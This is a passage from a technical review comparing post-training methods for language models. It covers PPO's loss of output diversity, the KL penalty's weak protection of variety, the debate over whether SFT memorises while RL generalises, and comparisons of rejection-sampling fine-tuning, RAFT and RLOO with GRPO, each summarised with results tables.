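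| One prompt, logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | Not reported |
| Across prompts, wording | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Across prompts, meaning | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Across prompts, logic | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score about 1/16, or 0.06, for diversity of wording and zero for diversity of meaning. The PPO model was therefore writing almost the same summary each time it was given the same post. But its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's.

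Kirk and colleagues say their results are the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF also causes mode collapse across prompts. The evidence for this is weaker. The difference was small with LLaMA, and with OPT it appeared in the meaning scores of the four smaller models but not the largest. Best-of-n with LLaMA showed no such loss in wording or meaning, so using a reward model does not by itself make answers to different prompts more alike.

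The missing best-of-n diversity values for a single prompt would show how much repetition comes from selecting by reward and how much from PPO. In theory, best-of-16 should narrow the answers much less than PPO did with OPT. By the rank formula, 95% of its picks come from the top 17% of the SFT model's answers, which still leaves many different summaries.

PPO's effect on the diversity of longer answers is less clear. In early tests of AlpacaFarm's models, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspected that their measures suit short texts and that PPO's longer answers confused the comparison. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability of LLM-Generated Texts*, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) used the same AlpacaFarm models and their own models for technical questions. They concluded that RLHF made answers longer, more repetitive and less varied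 in syntax and meaning.

Comparing PPO only with SFT also hides any variety that SFT has already removed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the wording of answers to single prompts after each stage of a newer post-training process:

| Test data | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
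| News articles (CNN and Daily Mail) | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| News articles (XSum) | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Story prompts | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Average of all eight datasets | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

On average, about 70% of the diversity loss occurred during SFT, but this varies by dataset, and on XSum most of the loss occurred during DPO. The final model still scored 0.84 on Reddit posts, so modern post-training can avoid a collapse like the one Kirk and colleagues saw with OPT.

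### Why the objective favours a single answer

The KL penalty might seem to protect variety, since it keeps the model close to the SFT model. To see how much protection it gives, we can split the divergence into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) − E[log π_ref(y | x)]

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, which is higher when the probability is spread over more of them. Putting this into the RL objective gives

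E[r(x, y) + β · log π_ref(y | x)] + β · H(π)

The first part is highest when the model always gives the one answer with the best combination of reward and probability under the reference model. Only the last term, weighted by β, favours variety.

At β = 0.05, that weight is small. Suppose the reference model gives 16 answers to a prompt with equal probability. Keeping that even spread gives an entropy of log 16, or 2.77 nats, which adds 0.05 × 2.77 = 0.14 reward points. Always giving the best answer is therefore better if its reward is more than 0.14 points above the average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers would prefer an answer with that lead to one with average reward only about 53% of the time, so a barely noticeable difference in quality is enough to outweigh all the variety.

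The earlier example, in which answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, shows how this depends on β. The last column is a simple measure of diversity for one prompt.

| | A | B | C | Mean reward | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 44.5% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.240 | 0.574 | 0.185 | 0.95 | 57.8% |
| RL optimum, β = 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 64.4% |
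| RL optimum, β = 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.967 | 1.97 | 6.4% |
| RL optimum, β = 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 0.0% |

A little optimisation makes the answers more varied here, because the reference model mostly gives A and the reward favours the rarer answers. Variety disappears only when β is small compared with the differences in reward.

### A stronger KL penalty did not restore variety

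Kirk and colleagues trained summarisation models with the penalty strength, β, set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher values generally gave worse summaries, as expected, but they also gave less variety for a single prompt. This suggests that a weak penalty isn't what reduces variety.

In theory, raising β moves the optimum back towards the SFT model, so quality should fall towards SFT's level while variety recovers. Since both fell, PPO was probably not reaching the optimum of its own objective. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the problem seems to be how PPO approximates its target rather than the target itself.

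One possible explanation is that the penalty also rewards answers that are likely under the SFT model. If training responds more to that than to the entropy term, a stronger penalty would push the model towards the SFT model's most typical summary. Kirk and colleagues did not test this and offer no theoretical explanation of their own. A developer therefore can't assume that raising β will restore variety.

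### What a single-answer win rate leaves out

A win rate based on one answer per prompt doesn't measure variety. A model that gives the same good answer every time scores as well as one that gives many equally good answers. If the varied model's answers also include some bad ones, it scores worse.

The choice of measure can even reverse which model looks better. Suppose the SFT model's answers have an average reward of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. RL raises the average to 1 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.3. If rewards are normally distributed and a perfect scorer picks the best answer, the average reward of that answer is as follows:

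| Answers sampled per prompt | SFT model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.53 |

With one answer per prompt, RL seems to have added a great deal, and the RL model would win 83% of direct comparisons. From nine answers upwards, the SFT model is the better one to sample from. WebGPT's small gain from combining PPO with best-of-64 fits this pattern. (Pass@k makes the same trade-off visible on problems with a known correct answer.)

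Lowering the sampling temperature also makes answers less varied, without any RL, and often improves them. Kirk and colleagues' best-of-16 did better at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1.0. A fairer test of PPO would compare it with the SFT model at a temperature that makes the two equally varied. If PPO still did better, reduced randomness alone would not explain its gain.

Whether the lost variety matters depends on the use. It matters little to someone who wants a single summary. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice for writing stories, for red-teaming (searching for prompts that make a model misbehave) and for sampling many answers to select from. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, goes further and argues that the loss "cripples creative uses". InstructGPT's customers often wanted open-ended writing, but its main win rates came from comparing single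 answers, so they don't measure variety.

### Variety among good answers

The main reply to this criticism is that some of the lost variety was never useful. If an SFT model's 16 answers differ because six are broken, removing the broken ones lowers the model's diversity score but makes the model more useful.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore propose counting only good answers:

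Effective semantic diversity = number of valid answers with different meanings / number of answers sampled

They tested this on 108 open-ended programming prompts, which describe a program's input but not what it should do. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs. For 100 story prompts, an AI judge scored each story's quality and how similar each pair of stories was.

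RL models were often less diverse than SFT models on measures that ignore quality. On effective diversity, which accounts for quality, models trained with DPO or RL scored higher than SFT models on both code and stories. On code, they scored higher because far more of their programs were valid, although their valid programs were less varied than those of the SFT models.

A made-up example shows how all these results can hold at once. Suppose an SFT model writes 16 programs, of which six are valid and all six do different things. An RL model also writes 16, of which 14 are valid, but those 14 do only nine different things. The RL model's effective diversity is 9/16, or 0.56, compared with 6/16, or 0.38, for the SFT model. Yet 36% of the RL model's valid programs repeat another one, while none of the SFT model's do.

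*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) measures the average difference in wording between two correct answers to the same question. This leaves out the first effect, because producing more correct answers does not in itself raise the score. Effective diversity suits a developer who pays for every sample and can use only the good ones, while variety among correct answers matters more to one who can draw many samples and discard bad ones cheaply.

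Shypula and colleagues' results have two weaknesses as evidence about RL. A program can pass their validity test even if it does something pointless. They also compared publicly released models, some of which differ in more than the training method. For Llama 2, the SFT models come from the Tülu 2 project, while the PPO models are Meta's own chat models, which were trained on different data. The Tülu 3 models allow a cleaner comparison because each training stage starts from the model produced by the previous one.

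### Rewarding variety directly

If RL reduces variety because the reward doesn't include it, adding variety to the reward should help. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tests this with a method called Darling, which uses a trained model to judge whether answers differ in meaning and combines the result with the usual quality reward during online RL. On five benchmarks of open-ended tasks, models trained with Darling gave better and more novel answers than models trained with RL that rewarded quality alone. The paper's explanation for the higher quality is that rewarding variety makes the model explore more during training. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) also rewards differences in meaning, and reports more variety with little loss of quality on tasks including summaries, stories and reasoning.

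*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reverses the usual objective and maximises entropy while requiring a minimum level of quality. The resulting models produced better and more varied answers than ordinary RLHF models in every setting tested. An earlier method, SPL, also produced more varied answers than RLHF in most cases, but with two of the Llama models its answers were worse than the starting model's.

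The method in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) increased the diversity of two Gemma models' answers by 16.7% and 6.2% over ordinary RLHF, with similar reward-model scores. On general instructions, its answers were also more varied in wording than the SFT model's. So an RL stage does not have to reduce variety, and the loss that Kirk and colleagues measured applies to PPO with a reward for quality alone.

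## The claim that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model with each method on two tasks and then tested it under new rules. Scores under the new rules rose with RL and fell with SFT, in some cases almost to zero. Later studies closed or reversed the gap by changing the variety and difficulty of SFT's training prompts, or the source and number of its training answers. SFT therefore does not have to memorise, but on the harder reasoning tests it matched RL only when trained on answers from models that had already gone through RL.

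### Card games and street directions

In the first task, the model got four playing cards and had to write a formula that used each number once and equalled 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 under the rules in the training prompts, and as 11, 12 and 13 under those in the test prompts. In the second task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It had to choose compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

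Each task had a text version and an image version. For the image versions, Chu and colleagues also ran a test that kept the rules and changed the pictures. They trained on black suits and tested on red ones, and trained on New York routes and tested on 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

All the runs started from Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta, after a first round of SFT. The team then continued with either PPO or more SFT, and compared the two at equal compute. SFT trained the model on correct answers. PPO's reward came from a program. In the card game, the program gave 5 points for a correct formula and deducted points for mistakes. The model had up to five attempts at each hand of cards, and saw the program's feedback on its earlier attempts.

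| Test | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new rule, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, new rule, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, new rule, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, new rule, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

(The navigation scores under the new rule are shares of single steps, not of whole routes.)

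SFT lowered the score in every row. On text navigation, the starting model chose the right relative direction four times out of five, and after more SFT it almost never did. RL's gains were much less consistent. On the card tasks with a new rule, they were only three or four points, and the RL model still failed about 85% of the time. The gain in new cities was far larger, but that test had only 18 routes, of which the RL model completed 14 (77.8%).

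RL also depended on the first round of SFT. When the team applied RL directly to the base model on the text card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer to score. And RL couldn't fix a navigation model that SFT had already overfitted to the old rule. The experiment therefore compares a little SFT followed by RL with a little SFT followed by a lot more SFT.

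### Equal compute, unequal practice

Chu and colleagues estimated the compute for SFT on D tokens as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters. RL requires 6ND plus 2N for every token processed while generating answers, and they estimated about six such tokens per training token in the card game. RL therefore uses three times as much compute per training token (18N compared with 6N). At equal compute, SFT trained on about three times as many tokens, which gave it more opportunity to overfit to the one rule in its training data.

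The RL model also practised correcting itself after feedback, and the test allowed retries. At a fixed compute budget, RL improved the score under the new card rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts but by only 0.48 points with one. So most of RL's advantage on this test may come from learning to use feedback, which SFT on single correct answers doesn't teach.

Chu and colleagues tried to correct for this by running SFT on transcripts that included mistakes and the program's feedback, but the model still got worse under the new rule. They concluded that memorisation comes from the nature of SFT rather than from its data. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one alternative dataset, and the replies tested several others.

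### Prompts that never change

If every training prompt gives the same rule, a model can ignore the rule and still get every training answer right. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains most of SFT's failure. The experiments used the text card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The SFT models learned Sokoban from 3,981 single moves, all with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts renamed the commands, for example to the numbers 1 to 4.

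The researchers' best evidence is a test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 93% of these puzzles after SFT, close to its 98% on ordinary ones. The model could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instruction to use numbers. During SFT, success on renamed commands typically rose briefly and then collapsed, so the length of training also matters.

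Lin and colleagues diversified the prompts in the SFT data by replacing Sokoban's commands with four random words in each example and varying the value of the face cards. They also added worked reasoning before each answer. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban, old commands | Sokoban, numbers | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, old rule | Cards, face cards are 5 | Cards, face cards are 11, 12, 13 |
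|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 80% |

Training on varied prompts was enough for SFT to handle the renamed commands, on which it beat RL by 89% to 69%. The training answers came from a search program, so the SFT data didn't depend on an RL-trained model.

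However, varied prompts barely helped with the card rule that Chu and colleagues had used, raising success only from 6% to 7%. That rule also introduces numbers above 10, so it tests unfamiliar arithmetic as well as attention to the prompt. When face cards counted as 5, the model only had to read the new rule, and varied prompts raised success from 23% to 71%. Lin and colleagues' claim that prompt variety resolves the earlier failures is therefore too strong for the card game, where worked reasoning made the difference.

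The team generated the worked reasoning with Qwen3-8B, a newer model, after training it with RL on each task. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and kept the correct ones. The SFT data therefore consisted of solutions that RL had helped to produce, from a different model than the one in the RL comparison.

RL may also have been at a disadvantage. The results include no RL run labelled as using varied prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, RL was a weak baseline, solving only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles, though it did beat the best SFT model on hands of five cards, by 37% to 23%. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the tests, including those with changed rules. That probably helps SFT more, since a developer who can't see the new rule in advance wouldn't know when to stop training.

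Unvarying prompts can't fully explain the gap between the methods. Chu and colleagues also trained the RL model on only one rule, and it didn't learn to ignore the prompt as much as the SFT model did.

### Leaving out the hardest examples

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for that difference. GRPO learns nothing from prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, so it in effect trains only on prompts of medium difficulty. SFT trains on all examples, including those far beyond the model's current ability.

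The researchers tested this on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which takes images as well as text. One task was to name the object in a photograph, with 10,000 training images from 100 categories of ImageNet. The unfamiliar test images were artistic renditions and photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. The other task was to locate an object from a description. The researchers sampled eight answers per example and labelled the example easy if all were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise.

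The effect of SFT depended on how difficult the examples were, even with training sets of the same size. On artistic renditions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.3% before SFT, 59.4% after training on easy examples, 58.7% after medium ones and 43.3% after hard ones. The hard examples raised its score on ordinary photographs by seven points, so the model was learning from them, but it lost some of its existing ability.

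Lu and colleagues then compared SFT on selected examples with SFT and GRPO on the full dataset. The table gives averages over four unfamiliar test sets, two for each task, and accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Training | Unfamiliar, 3B | Unfamiliar, 7B | Ordinary photographs, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.7% | 59.1% | 78.3% |
| SFT, all examples | 56.5% | 57.6% | 93.7% |
| GRPO, all examples | 58.3% | 59.5% | 90.8% |
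| SFT, medium only | 59.0% | 60.4% | 92.2% |
| SFT, easy and medium | 59.4% | 62.1% | 91.4% |

SFT on the selected examples beat GRPO and took between a third and a fifth of the time, including the sampling needed to sort the examples. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the full dataset, but they produced the largest updates to the weights. Adding 5% of them to the easy and medium examples lowered the larger model's score on artistic renditions by 3.7 points.

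GRPO ended only 0.4 to 0.6 points above the starting models on unfamiliar tests. It appears to generalise better in this case almost entirely because ordinary SFT made the models worse on those tests.

Selection by difficulty has a price, because hard examples are where SFT can teach answers that the model never gives by itself. Leaving them out lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.3 points. The sorting also needs what RL needs, samples from the model and a check on each answer, though only once. Lu and colleagues tested mainly small models and partial fine-tuning of the weights. (Chaudhry varied the difficulty of prompts for RFT as well.)

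### Where the answers come from, and how many there are

SFT usually trains on one answer per prompt, while an RL run samples many. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,400 math problems, with eight answers to each, and tested it on five math benchmarks and twelve covering science, planning, languages and other subjects outside math.

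For SFT, the team used answers to the same problems from either the stronger Qwen3-14B or the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B itself. The first experiment used one correct answer per problem. A later one used about 138,000 answers, a number they matched to the RL run. The table gives averages over the twelve benchmarks outside math, on which the base model scored 33.8.

| Training | One correct answer per problem | Number of answers matched to RL |
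|---|---|---|
| SFT on the stronger model's answers | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| SFT on the best mixture | 40.1 (30% from the stronger model) | 44.4 (10% from the stronger model) |
| RL | 43.8 | 43.8 |

With one answer per problem, SFT on either source did about as well as RL in math but much worse than RL elsewhere. With the larger dataset, SFT on the RL-trained model's answers matched RL outside math too. Training for several passes over a smaller dataset took about the same compute but gave lower scores outside math, so the number of different answers mattered more than the amount of training.

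The headline result, that SFT can generalise better than RL, is weak. The best mixture leads RL by 0.6 points, which is about one standard error of the difference, and it was the best of several. Hou and colleagues trained each model only once, and random variation between training runs could easily be larger than this lead. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture took half its answers from each source and scored 42.6, compared with 42.5 for RL. A fair reading of both results is that SFT can generalise as well as RL.

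The source of the answers made a much larger difference. At the same number of answers, SFT on the stronger model's data stayed 7.1 points below RL. With both base models, SFT matched RL only when at least half of its data came from the RL-trained version of the same model. SFT can therefore pass on what a model learned through RL, including the part that transfers beyond math, but these results don't show that a developer could have skipped the RL run. The comparison matched the number of answers and left out the compute used for that run.

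Answer format may also explain part of the gap. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should score around 10%. With one answer per problem, the model trained on the stronger model's data scored 1.1% there, and the RL model scored 45.7%. A score that far below chance suggests that the scoring program often couldn't find an answer in the model's output. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for 71% of the average gap between these two models. If format is the cause, RL's lead in reasoning is smaller than the averages suggest.

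### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think more data helps because it contains more of the unusual ways to solve a problem. They had another language model label the methods in each answer, and it found 138, from completing the square to p-adic valuations. A few methods appear constantly, but most are rare. One answer per problem from the RL-trained model included 101 methods that appear at least 100 times, eight answers per problem included 132, and the answers sampled during the RL run included 137.

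The models trained on more answers also used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them. To test the cause, the researchers trained a model on answers that used only the more common methods. It used rare methods 455 times on MMLU-Pro, 40 in correct answers. The model trained on unrestricted data used them 550 times, 108 in correct answers.

This is good evidence that models pick up rare methods from their training data, but weaker evidence that these methods explain the higher scores, because a model that doesn't know the rare method may solve the same question another way.

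The paper also makes a theoretical argument using a very simple network and questions that each have K correct methods. SFT strengthens each method in proportion to how often it appears in the data. In a test that requires one particular method, SFT almost always succeeds if that method makes up at least 1/log K of the training data, but succeeds at most half the time if it makes up 1/K or less. RL's reward in this setup is the total probability of all correct answers, which favours no correct method over another, so RL learns them all equally.

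The theoretical model computes the expected reward exactly and starts with no preference between methods, but a real RL run learns only from the answers it samples. A method that the language model seldom uses therefore has few chances to earn a reward. Kirk and colleagues found that PPO could leave a model giving nearly the same summary every time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL preserves every good answer.

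About 71% of the answers in the matched dataset were wrong. GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers, but SFT imitated them here, and its scores outside math still improved. Two language models graded a sample of these answers and judged the intermediate steps at least mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones made no real difference (43.4 compared with 43.7). Much of the data's value apparently lies in the RL-trained model's reasoning, whether or not the final answer is right.

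### DeepSeek-R1 and the stronger teacher

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made a well-known comparison of the two methods when it developed DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with RL on verifiable rewards. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter base model directly with RL, and another with SFT on R1's answers. Training on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. Lu and colleagues cite this work for the finding that distillation can beat RL in relatively small models.

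They also found a small advantage for SFT. They trained their two models on 6,400 verified answers to problems that combine text and images, generated by GLM-4.5, a large teacher model. After SFT on these answers, the models averaged 48.5% and 53.9% on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 48.1% and 53.1% after GRPO. Keeping only problems of medium difficulty raised the SFT averages to 50.1% and 55.3%.

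This result is useful to a developer who has access to a strong teacher model, because distillation gives a small model solutions it might never find through its own attempts. But the two small models being compared no longer get the same information. One learns from its own attempts and an answer key, while the other learns from complete solutions by a much more capable model.

DeepSeek's result also doesn't make RL unnecessary, because RL produced the teacher model, R1. Without RL, R1's answers would have been different and presumably worse. The choice is between running RL on the small model directly and running it on a large model and fine-tuning the small one on that model's answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 would also have depended on RL if some of the highly rated answers in its training data came from models trained with PPO.

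Performance in the training domain may also be a poor guide to how well a model transfers. In Hou and colleagues' first experiment, the model distilled by SFT on the stronger model's answers averaged 50.3 in math, almost the same as the RL model's 50.9, but scored 8.9 points lower than the RL model on the other benchmarks.

### Turning demonstrations into a reward

All these replies give SFT better data. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, instead gave RL the same demonstrations as SFT. For each prompt, the base model writes eight answers, and each one earns a reward for its similarity in meaning to the demonstration:

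r(y) = E(y) · E(y*) / (‖E(y)‖ ‖E(y*)‖)

Here y* is the demonstration and E turns a text into an embedding. The reward is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. SFT raises the probability of the demonstration's exact words, while this reward is also high for a good paraphrase.

The researchers trained three base models, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on 100,000 demonstrations from each of two datasets. With one of the datasets, RLSR raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval to 26.3%, compared with 21.0% for SFT. SFT followed by RLSR did best, with 30.7%. So the model seems to learn partly different things from the two methods, and the demonstrations were still useful as a reward after the model had been trained on them with SFT.

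Results on the other benchmarks are more mixed. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B with the second dataset, using the larger of two embedding models.

| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.4 | 48.9 | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| MATH | 25.0 | 20.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.0 | 41.6 | 44.1 | 41.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 56.7 | 65.2 | 62.8 | 64.6 |

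RLSR beats SFT on the first three, mainly because SFT made the model worse while RLSR barely changed it. On code, where the model had room to improve, SFT improved it more. Lu and colleagues also found, with images, that SFT changes the model more, improving its results on some tests and worsening them on others.

RLSR had some advantages over SFT. Its embedding model supplied outside knowledge of which texts mean the same thing, and RL used far more compute. Wang and colleagues also adjusted RL's learning rate for each family of models but used a single rate for all SFT runs, so SFT with a lower learning rate might have done less damage.

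### What is left of the claim

The strong version of the claim, that SFT inherently memorises, is wrong. A model trained with SFT alone on varied prompts followed renamed commands better than the RL model did. More varied data also helped with summaries in Karouzos and colleagues' study, where adding news articles to the SFT data nearly closed the gap with GRPO on news.

A weaker version of the claim has good support. When both methods use the same narrow set of prompts, RL is less likely than SFT to damage abilities the model already has. This is probably because RL only reinforces answers the model already gives, whereas SFT can push it toward answers it would almost never write. When Lin and colleagues added a penalty to keep the SFT model close to its starting point, it followed changed instructions better, though not as well as when it was trained on varied prompts. So distance from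 the starting model seems to be part of the explanation.

We don't yet know whether SFT could match RL's transfer to harder or different reasoning tasks without an RL-trained model to copy. RL automatically provides prompts at the right difficulty, answers in the model's own style and many different answers to each prompt, all of which the replies had to build into SFT's data. Sampling from the model and fine-tuning on the correct answers could also provide much of this. Lu and colleagues included models trained this way in their reasoning tests, where they averaged 47.6% and 53.2% at the two model sizes, both within about half a point of GRPO.

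## Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning on the model's own best answers

Lu and colleagues' models did almost as well after fine-tuning on their own correct answers, known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), as after GRPO. In other studies, the gap between RFT and RL ranges from almost nothing to more than ten points. Much of this variation seems to come from how often RFT draws new samples. RFT usually comes fairly close to RL when it keeps sampling from the current model, as RL does, but it can fall well short when it samples only once, from the starting model, as in AlpacaFarm.

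### One prompt and eight answers

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a math problem and a program marks the first three correct. Let gᵢ stand for ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), the direction in which the weights must move to make answer i more likely. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The two methods then move the weights along

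RFT: g₁ + g₂ + g₃

GRPO: 1.29 · (g₁ + g₂ + g₃) − 0.77 · (g₄ + g₅ + g₆ + g₇ + g₈)

The GRPO line applies to the first update after sampling and leaves out the KL penalty and any adjustment for length. RFT trains on the three correct answers and discards the other five. GRPO also makes the five wrong answers less likely.

The weights change with the number of correct answers:

| Correct answers out of 8 | RFT, weight on each correct answer | GRPO, weight on each correct answer | GRPO, weight on each wrong answer |
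|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to train on | None to train on | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | None |

The model learns nothing from eight wrong answers under either method. When all eight are correct, it still learns nothing under GRPO, but RFT trains it on them as usual.

The methods also weight easy and hard prompts differently. If RFT keeps every correct answer, a prompt with seven correct answers gets seven times as much weight as a prompt with one. Under GRPO, the correct answers to these two prompts get the same total weight, 2.65. An RFT developer can avoid the imbalance by keeping the same number of answers for each prompt.

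### RLOO and RAFT at equal samples

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested what a developer loses by discarding the lower-scoring answers when the reward comes from a preference model. Their version of RFT was RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which samples k answers per prompt from the current model, fine-tunes on the best one and repeats. They compared it with RLOO, a simple RL algorithm that uses all k answers and moves the weights along

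(1/k) · Σᵢ [R(yᵢ) − average reward of the other k − 1 answers] · gᵢ

where R is the reward-model score minus a KL penalty. In the example with three correct answers out of eight, and with no penalty, the terms in brackets are 0.71 for a correct answer and −0.43 for a wrong one. These are the GRPO weights multiplied by a constant, because RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation.

The team trained models on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and assistant dialogues (HH). For each task and base model, every method used the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared 1,000 answers from each model with reference answers from the dataset.

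| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, LLaMA 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, 2 samples per prompt | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% | 56.1% |
| RLOO, 2 samples per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 61.3% |
| RAFT, 4 samples per prompt | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 59.5% |
| RLOO, 4 samples per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 61.9% |

RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a difference is about two points, so RLOO's small leads on dialogue with four samples could be noise. Its average lead was larger with two samples, probably because choosing the better of two answers improves the training data less. If rewards are normally distributed, the better of two answers scores on average only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for the best of four. On the reward itself, RLOO with two samples did about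 as well as RAFT with four, or better.

RAFT was also more sensitive to errors in the reward. When Ahmadian and colleagues added strong random noise to the scores during training, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's. RAFT trains only on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, so if noise gives a bad answer the top score, the model learns to imitate it. This could be a serious disadvantage with human preference labels, which are often inconsistent.

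Both methods sampled from the current model, so fresher data can't explain RLOO's lead. With four samples, RLOO and RAFT also wrote answers of similar length, at 60.6 and 62.4 tokens. The comparison is good evidence that the lower-scoring answers contain useful information. However, GPT-4 was the only judge, and the study did not test for overoptimisation. The PPO results also look like those of a failed run. On dialogue with LLaMA, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens and won 32.0% of comparisons, so the paper's claim that simpler RL methods beat PPO deserves less weight than its comparison of RLOO with RAFT.

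### RAFT and GRPO on mathematics

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap between RAFT and GRPO when using a verifiable reward. The team trained on a collection of about 860,000 math problems. In each iteration, the current model gave four answers to each of 1,024 problems. The team tuned every method and measured accuracy on three math benchmarks, averaged over 16 attempts.

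| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's gain over the starting model with Qwen and 84% with Llama. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to correct for making several updates on the same batch of samples. Like RAFT, it trains only on correct answers, and it achieved 99% of GRPO's gain with Qwen and 95% with Llama.

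Training only on correct answers hurt RAFT++ later in the run. It improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. By then, the entropy of RAFT++'s answers had fallen sharply, so the model produced fewer different solutions. When the researchers loosened the clipping limit on increases in probability, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ did better late in training.

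Xiong and colleagues also investigated why GRPO beats REINFORCE, the basic RL algorithm that GRPO and RLOO build on. Their version of REINFORCE gave each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer −1, without comparing it with the other answers to the same problem. If all four answers to a problem were wrong, the update made all four less likely but contained no information about what would be better. In tests with the Llama model, dropping these problems raised the training reward more than any other single change. Dropping problems with four correct answers helped little, as did dividing the rewards by their standard deviation.

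GRPO automatically ignores problems where every sampled answer is wrong, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that this explains most of its advantage over REINFORCE. RAFT ignores them too, which helps explain how it can beat REINFORCE on Llama without learning from any wrong answers. But ignoring these problems probably isn't the whole explanation. In their own experiments, a variant of REINFORCE that subtracted the group's mean reward did not improve reward, even though the subtraction also gives these problems zero weight.

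### What wrong answers contribute

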